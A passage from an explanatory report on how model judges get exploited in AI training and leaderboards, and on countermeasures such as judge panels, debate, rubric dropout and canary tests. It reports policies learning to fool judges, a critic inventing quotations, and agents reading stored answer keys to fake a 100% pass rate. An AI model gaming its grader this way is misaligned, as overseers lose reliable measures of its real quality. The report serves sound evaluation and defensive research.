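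Two other changes address parts of the dispute. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of an anonymously tested model as preliminary until the model receives enough votes after its release, so readers can see that noise may have inflated the score. If a score appears before the public release, the developer must also confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. This rule would cover a case like Llama 4. Neither change affects a model that developers have tuned to voters' tastes and then released unchanged.

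By October 2026, the text leaderboard showed style-controlled ratings by default, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*. Arena also shows the range of ranks each model could have given the confidence intervals, which matters because the top models are very close. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reported that in the week of November 16, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points and Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1503. A 24-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons. The models in seventh to tenth place were within 2 points of one another, including Claude Opus 4.6, which had been on the leaderboard since February. An inflation of 11 points, which Arena estimates for 50 tests, would have lifted the seventh-placed model to third.

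Developers have a strong incentive to gain places on the Arena leaderboard. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every major AI laboratory uses the leaderboard and that Arena's paid evaluations were bringing in $100 million a year by June.

Arena now uses a model judge too. In June 2026, it launched a leaderboard that scores agents on signs of success or failure during real tasks, such as whether users downloaded the resulting files or had to correct the agent. One score measures how reliably an agent uses the command line. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, simple rules used to decide whether a failed command was the agent's mistake, but they sometimes counted correct tests and empty searches as failures. A model judge replaced those rules in October. It probably makes fewer mistakes on ordinary sessions, but developers can now optimize for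 a judge's verdicts on a site that began with human votes.

### When the judge is part of the competing systems

On Arena, developers tune their models to a preference they can't copy exactly. In information retrieval, the field behind search engines, developers can build the grader into their systems. Many of these systems include a reranker, which reorders search results to put the most relevant documents first. Language models can do this well, and they can also grade the results. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a 2026 workshop paper, argues that using similar models for both jobs undermines the evaluation.

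Using a model judge as a component of a system improves the results. When researchers reranked real challenge submissions with a model judge, human assessors also found the results better. Problems arise when the same kind of judge is then used to rank the systems.

Suppose a query has five relevant documents, and an ordinary search system puts three of them in its top five. A model judge approves only four of the relevant documents, plus one irrelevant one. If the system uses this judge to rerank its results, those five documents move to the top. Human assessors would then give it 4 out of 5, a real improvement on 3, but the judge gives it 5. A competing system that finds all five relevant documents without the judge's help gets 5 from the human assessors and 4 from the judge, so the judge ranks the worse system first.

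The paper describes how this could affect a whole field. Researchers test a judge against human assessors and find that it agrees with them on the systems available at the time. Developers then widely adopt the judge's signals because they find that these improve their systems. The next round of systems differs from those used to test the judge, but the leaderboard shows no sign of a problem. This can happen without any developer trying to cheat, because the judge's mistakes now appear in both the systems and the grades.

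According to the paper, using several judges or rewording their instructions offers limited protection because developers can build anything the evaluator uses, except human judgment, into their own systems. The paper recommends checking the judge against new human assessments of the current systems in every round.

### How human voters compare with model judges

Like model judges, human voters reward length and can favor an answer because of where it appears. Since March 2026, Arena has turned a tenth of its one-model chats into comparisons between two models. In these comparisons, voters favored the answer on the left, and they also favored models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena now corrects for both biases when it calculates ratings.

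People and model judges seem to differ on tone. Arena's voters preferred very positive answers to neutral ones, while the judges tested by Lukassen and colleagues (2026) gave lower scores to answers with an emotional tone. The two results aren't fully comparable, because Lukassen and colleagues also tested sad, angry and fearful rewrites. Still, tuning a model's tone for human votes could lower its judged win rate, and tuning it for model judges could lose human votes.

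People are much harder than model judges to fool with an answer that ignores the question. They probably wouldn't often vote for the constant response that beat every verified model on AlpacaEval, or for the non-answers that brought an 8-billion-parameter policy close to o3 on creative writing in Arena-Hard.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that training on human feedback made wrong answers more convincing to people, as Zhou found with model judges. So when human approval is the training target, it too can rise without a matching rise in correctness.

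This limits the exception for human judgment that the retrieval paper describes. A developer can't build a human assessor into a search system, but can train a model on thousands of past votes, and the model will reflect the voters' tastes and mistakes. New human ratings are still good evidence when the system was trained only on a model judge, as in the study by Goel and colleagues, where experts compared research plans. If the system was also trained on human preferences, the raters need enough time and expertise to check whether an answer is right.

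## Tests of safeguards

Experts can't grade every answer in a training run, so developers have looked for ways to make model judges harder to exploit. The simplest way is to use several judges and accept an answer only if they all accept it. If three judges each accept 40% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, all three will accept 6.4% of wrong answers.

### Several judges

Zhou tested a panel of three judges, one each from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, on a policy that had trained on its own verdicts about grade-school math problems. In the mildest of three runs, the panel accepted 44% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards. The average after training across all three runs was 65%.

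Shared errors explain part of this failure. Before training, the panel accepted 44% of wrong answers. It would have accepted 24% if the judges had erred at the same individual rates but independently. After training, it would have accepted 47% even with independent errors, because each judge accepted so many of the new wrong answers.

Zhou's explanation is that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of a policy's wrong answers look plausible, and each judge accepts 95% of those and 5% of the rest. Each judge then accepts half of all wrong answers. If their errors were independent, a panel of three that must agree unanimously would accept 12.5% of wrong answers, but it accepts 43% because the judges tend to accept the same ones. If training makes every wrong answer look plausible, the unanimous panel accepts 86%, and a majority vote would accept 99%. Zhou proves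 that, under this model, no voting rule can reliably reject an answer that looks plausible to every judge, unless one more vote to accept can make the rule reject the answer.

Using the panel as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers it accepted from 41% to 73%, while accuracy didn't change. A larger Qwen judge not used in training accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%.

Earlier work on reward models had similar results. According to *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues found that groups of reward models reduce overoptimization without eliminating it, partly because their members share errors. The paper also reports that when judges share mistaken doubts about an answer, a policy trained on their verdicts learns to refuse, even when the judges are combined in a jury.

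Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much information a panel adds. Nine frontier models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, on items that 100 people had each labeled. The nine judges were worth only about two independent votes. A standard formula shows how this can happen. If the average correlation between judges' errors is ρ, then n judges are worth about

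n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, so a correlation of 0.44 is enough to reduce nine votes to two. The best single judge did at least as well as the panel in every condition. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters, even with access to the correct answers.

Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, suggests giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. This stops several near-copies from outvoting a different model, but it can't produce a correct verdict when all the judges are wrong.

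Panels are more useful when the problem is false alarms. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes judges that monitor MagicSchool, a set of AI tools for schools. At first, only 0.6% of their flags pointed to a real failure. The team then chose a suitable model for each check, relaxed the rubrics and flagged an output only if every run of the judge failed it. The share of correct flags rose to 49%, and the judges still caught every case in a test set of egregious failures.

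But the same rule would be dangerous as a training reward, because an answer passes if even one run accepts it. If a judge accepts a bad answer 30% of the time and its runs are independent, the answer has an 83% chance of passing at least one of five runs.

### Answering before judging

Zhou had much better results from requiring a single judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. Telling the judge to recompute the answer and reject it when unsure wasn't enough.

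| What the Qwen3-4B judge does | Wrong answers it accepts after self-play |
|---|---|
| Scores the policy's answer | 91% |
| Follows an instruction to recompute the answer | 71.9% |
| Writes its own answer first, then compares | 1.2% |
| Solves the problem without seeing the policy's answer | 1.0% |

The figures in the two middle rows come from 128 problems, and the others come from all 1,319. The judge could see the policy's answer in both middle rows, so hiding that answer isn't essential. A Llama judge also improved, accepting only 3.5% of wrong answers once it had to commit to its own answer first.

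There is a simple limit on how often such a judge can be wrong. If it accepts only answers that match its own, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake independently. Its false-positive rate therefore satisfies

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − s,

where s is the judge's accuracy on the problems that the policy got wrong. The Qwen judge solved 93% of the problems, which gives a limit of about 7%. The actual rate was lower because two models that are both wrong often give different wrong answers. The 71.9% in the second row is about ten times the limit, so that judge can't have been working independently. Seeing the policy's answer must have influenced its calculation.

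The method also worked as a training reward. Zhou repeated the self-play with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. Accuracy still didn't improve much, just as it hadn't when the answer key was the reward. In three runs with a Gemma policy, the judge accepted about 0.5% of wrong answers.

The limit is useful only if the judge can solve the problems. The judge in the Google DeepMind experiment solved about 67% of the competition problems, so its limit would be around 33%, and probably higher on the problems the policy got wrong. The judge would also reject many correct answers to problems it couldn't solve, which would penalize a policy for becoming better than the judge.

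The answers also have to be short enough to match. Two correct calculations end in the same number, but two good essays may have hardly a sentence in common, so a mismatch between essays isn't evidence about their quality. Programs fall in between. In Zhou's best-of-16 coding test, when the judges wrote their own solutions first, the gap between acceptance rate and true pass rate fell from 38 points to 23 for the 8-billion-parameter judge. It grew from 59 to 64 for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. Zhou suggests that judges of open-ended work could commit to a rubric in advance, but hasn't tested this.

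### Debate

When a judge can't solve a problem, another model may still point out a mistake in the solution. Kenton and colleagues tested this by training their Gemini policy to play two roles, a solver that wrote a solution to a competition problem and a critic that read the solution and argued against it. The same weaker judge as before then read both texts. If six of its eight votes favored the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's 0.25.

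With the critic, peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the judge alone and 77.3% for training with the answer key. The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The 2-point advantage is small, but Kenton and colleagues estimate from a pooled analysis a 99.9% probability that the peak was higher with the critic.

More importantly, accuracy with a critic stayed close to its peak instead of falling as it had with the judge alone. The judge's verdicts also stayed more reliable, and the solver no longer impersonated the judge. Without an answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy peaks, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is safer than one the developer has to stop at the right moment.

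Slower learning may explain some of this stability. To keep the two-player training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of its original value and trained the solver on only half of each batch. A solver that learns more slowly would take longer to learn to fool the judge.

Training could push the critic to exploit the judge just as it could the solver. In early experiments without a length limit, the critic's criticisms grew longer and it soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long arguments. Kenton and colleagues then penalized criticisms above a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, which stopped the critic from winning almost every time. With the 150-word limit, the critic still used bold text and emphatic language and sometimes dominated, but the solver's accuracy did not fall. A short limit also prevents the critic from fully explaining a subtle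 error.

Instructions had little effect on the critic compared with the reward. The default prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it rarely did so late in training. It pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but also objected to trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

The critic behaved worse when Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and kept its responses under 50 words. It made up quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply to the critic raised the judge's accuracy almost to the level of the ordinary debate with the stronger judge. Both versions were debates, so this is better evidence that the arguments themselves help. Preliminary experiments with the stronger judge found no benefit from a reply.

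Several simpler versions failed. Debates did no better than the judge alone when they allowed draws or used a critic that didn't train alongside the solver. When the solver was asked to number its steps, accuracy reached a lower peak and then dropped rapidly.

Other debate experiments have had mixed results. Kenton and colleagues describe work by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which the solver became more accurate but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. Elasky and colleagues (2026) found that debate without training helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. All of the 2026 training results come from mathematics, where a judge can check a disputed step. The judge may have nothing comparable to check when the dispute is over which of two essays is better.

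### Rubric dropout

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the reward for open-ended tasks less predictable. Each training step randomly removes some of a rubric's criteria, keeping at least three, and scores the policy on the rest. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same criteria because GRPO compares them with one another. A habit such as opening every answer with a tidy summary then earns credit for good organization only on steps that keep the organization criterion.

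They trained Qwen3 policies for 600 steps with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge to score the policies on separate benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the gold judge's scores, with averages over steps 400 to 600 in the last three columns.

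| Policy | Peak, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropout | Late, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Medicine** | | | | |
| 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| **Science** | | | | |
| 8B | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In the largest science run, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria removed. Peak scores hardly changed. The medical gains are only 0 to 3 points, and there was one run per setting, so some may be due to chance. The science gains are larger and appear at every model size.

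Removing 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than removing none, probably because too few remained to cover every aspect of a good answer. An alternative method called POW3R, which gives more weight to the criteria on which a policy's answers differ most, also lowered the late medical score, from 28.2 to 27.0.

Dropout might help because it gives the policy a less consistent signal from a single heavily weighted criterion, but its effect is limited because a shortcut still earns, on average, as much credit relative to other gains as before. Suppose two answers each score 5 points above their group's average, one because of a single criterion with weight 5 and the other because of five criteria with weight 1 each. If the program drops each criterion half the time, both answers have an average advantage of 2.5 points, but the standard deviation is 2.5 for the first and only 1.1 for the second.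 Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

Duplicate criteria weaken the method further. If three criteria measure nearly the same thing, dropping each criterion independently with probability one half removes all three one time in eight. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them together removes all three half the time. This version did better in both subjects and at every model size.

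Even so, the gold judge rejected many criteria that the training judge had credited. In the largest science run, these made up 37% of all criteria without dropout and about 30% with it.

### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty subtracts the KL divergence, multiplied by a weight, from the reward. With a weight of 0.05, an exploit that adds 0.5 to the judge's score still raises the penalized reward if it adds less than 10 nats of divergence. Many exploits, such as using more headings, add much less than that. The penalty also applies to real improvements, which may need larger changes.

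KL penalties have had mixed results in experiments. A penalty curbed exploitation in Ackermann and colleagues' grade-school math experiment, where accuracy otherwise collapsed even though the judge could see the correct answer. Liu, Yu and colleagues tried penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 on general user requests, and the policy exploited the judge at every setting. A fixed KL limit wouldn't be reliable either, because Wang's policies reached onset at very different distances from their starting points.

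Ackermann and colleagues prefer a different penalty, on the squared size of the gradient:

objective = average reward − γ × ‖gradient of the average reward‖².

The gradient is large where a small change to the policy has a large effect on the reward. If slightly different formatting turns a rejected answer into an accepted one, the judge is probably making a mistake, and the gradient penalty steers training away from such cases. The method outperformed a KL penalty across Ackermann and colleagues' experiments and prevented the collapse on math problems. But it offers less protection against a uniform bias. If a judge slightly overrates every friendly answer, the gradient would not reveal it. The researchers say they haven't shown whether the method avoids such errors.

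Stopping training at the right time can preserve more quality than dropout does. In every row of the dropout table, the peak score without dropout is higher than any late score with it. Without dropout, the largest science policy peaked at 67.5 near step 200, compared with 57.4 for the best dropout setting later in the run.

The training judge's score keeps rising after real quality peaks, so it can't show where the peak is. Finding the peak requires taking a gold measurement at regular intervals, or using an easier substitute such as the signal that Mahmoud and colleagues derived from the policy's own probabilities. The peak from one run is also a poor guide to the next if the judge, prompts or learning rate change. Picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result, so the final score should come from prompts that weren't used in the selection.

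### Designing the evaluation

All of these methods can fail, so a developer also needs an evaluation that would reveal the failure. Auditing the judge before training is a good first step. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google's October 2026 guidance on this recommends checking whether the judge gives the same output the same score each time, comparing its verdicts with those of human experts, and using at least two different models as judges. Using two models still misses any errors they share.

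For the comparison with experts, Google recommends a measure that corrects for chance agreement. The usual one is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, Ahmed, Sahai and Leong had fourteen models judge feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. The judges recognized more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the wrong feedback. If 90% of the feedback is correct, a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% gives the right verdict 89% of the time, but its kappa is only about 0.25. Google's guide *Build an expert judge*, on Chrome for Developers, recommends a kappa of at least 0.61.

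Better instructions can improve a judge on fixed outputs. Soumik tested nine methods for reducing bias, and the best raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with the reference verdicts by 11.5 points. The most accurate combination of judge and method had a kappa of only 0.55. *Judge Reliability Harness*, a tool that Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) released through the research organization RAND, helps developers test a judge before relying on it. None of these checks shows how well a judge will perform on outputs from a model trained to get high ratings from it.

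The audit should also use exactly the same setup as training. Lyu and colleagues gave their judges only the policy's boxed final answer or, if there was no box, the last 1,000 characters. Showing the judge the complete solution in a test could have produced different error rates. The method for parsing the verdict also has to match, since changing it can turn the same judge reply from a rejection into an acceptance.

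If some tasks have definite answers, a hidden answer key like Zhou's is the most reliable check during training. A judge not used in training is easier to add, but a policy can fool it too, as happened with the gold judge in Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiment.

Wahi recommends adding rules that no model can overrule. In the production system, one model drafts a change to an agent's prompt and another reviews it, but neither can apply it. A separate program first runs fixed checks, and a change that fails them can't go ahead even if the reviewer approves it. The program also keeps a frozen set of test cases hidden from both models. It warns if the pass rate rises on the training cases but not on the frozen ones.

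Some agents reached a 100% pass rate by reading answer keys stored in their environment, although their real pass rate was 68%. Wahi therefore adds canary cases, which an agent can't pass without cheating. A canary might ask for a random number that appears only in the answer key.

Frozen tests can contain mistakes. In one instance, a data-loading error reversed some of the human reviewers' decisions, and the optimizer deleted correct compliance rules to match the reversed decisions. Small test sets are also imprecise, since one result in a set of 17 cases changes the pass rate by about 6 percentage points.

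For open-ended work, the best available check is to have people compare the current policy's answers with the baseline's at each checkpoint. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. Reducing it to 3 points takes almost 1,100 comparisons.

### A worked protocol

Suppose an insurance company trains a model to answer customers' questions, using a model judge for the reward. After 500 training steps, the judge prefers the new model's answers to the old model's in 74% of comparisons. The company wants to know whether it can advertise this as an improvement. The figures in this example are invented, but the procedure applies to any claim of this kind.

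Before training, the company writes down what makes one answer better than another, so that the judge and the human raters apply the same standard. It sets aside 400 customer questions for evaluating checkpoints, another 400 for a final test, and 1,000 factual questions with known answers, such as the deductible on a given policy. None of these questions appear in the training data. The company also tests the judge, set up as it will be in training, on answers that people have already compared, and reads a few thousand of the old model's answers for habits that the judge might overrate. For example, the judge might give higher scores to answers that end by claiming an expert has checked them. A simple rule can reject those answers during training, but the policy may then learn another habit that the judge overrates.

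Every 100 steps, human raters compare the old and new models' answers to the first 400 questions. They don't know which model wrote which answer, and the order is random. The training judge and a judge from another model family compare the same pairs. A program checks the factual answers.

| Step | Training judge | Unused judge | Human raters | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
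| 100 | 57% | 56% | 55% | 75% |
| 200 | 63% | 60% | 59% | 78% |
| 300 | 68% | 63% | 60% | 78% |
| 400 | 71% | 66% | 58% | 76% |
| 500 | 74% | 69% | 56% | 73% |

The company decided in advance to stop optimizing once the judged win rate had risen at two checkpoints in a row without a rise in the human-judged win rate. By step 500, when this happened, the judged win rate had risen by 24 points and the human-judged win rate by 6, so about 18 points of the gain came from exploiting the judge. Checking against the unused judge would have missed most of this exploitation.

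Between steps 200 and 500, the human win rate falls by 3 points. The margin of error on that difference is about 5 points, even with the same questions at both checkpoints, so the human ratings alone can't show that the answers got worse. The factual questions are more informative because there are 1,000 of them. Accuracy on them falls by 5 points, with a margin of error of about 3, so the later model really is less accurate.

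The human results for steps 200, 300 and 400 are too close to separate. The company chooses step 200, which has had the least optimization and ties for the highest factual accuracy. Raters then compare answers to the 400 questions saved for the final test, and the new model wins 58%, with an interval from 53% to 63%. The company can defend the claim that people prefer the new model's answers in about 58% of comparisons, but not the 74%.

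This takes 2,400 human comparisons, or 200 hours of work at five minutes each. If the company can collect only 400 comparisons, it should use them all on the version it plans to release.
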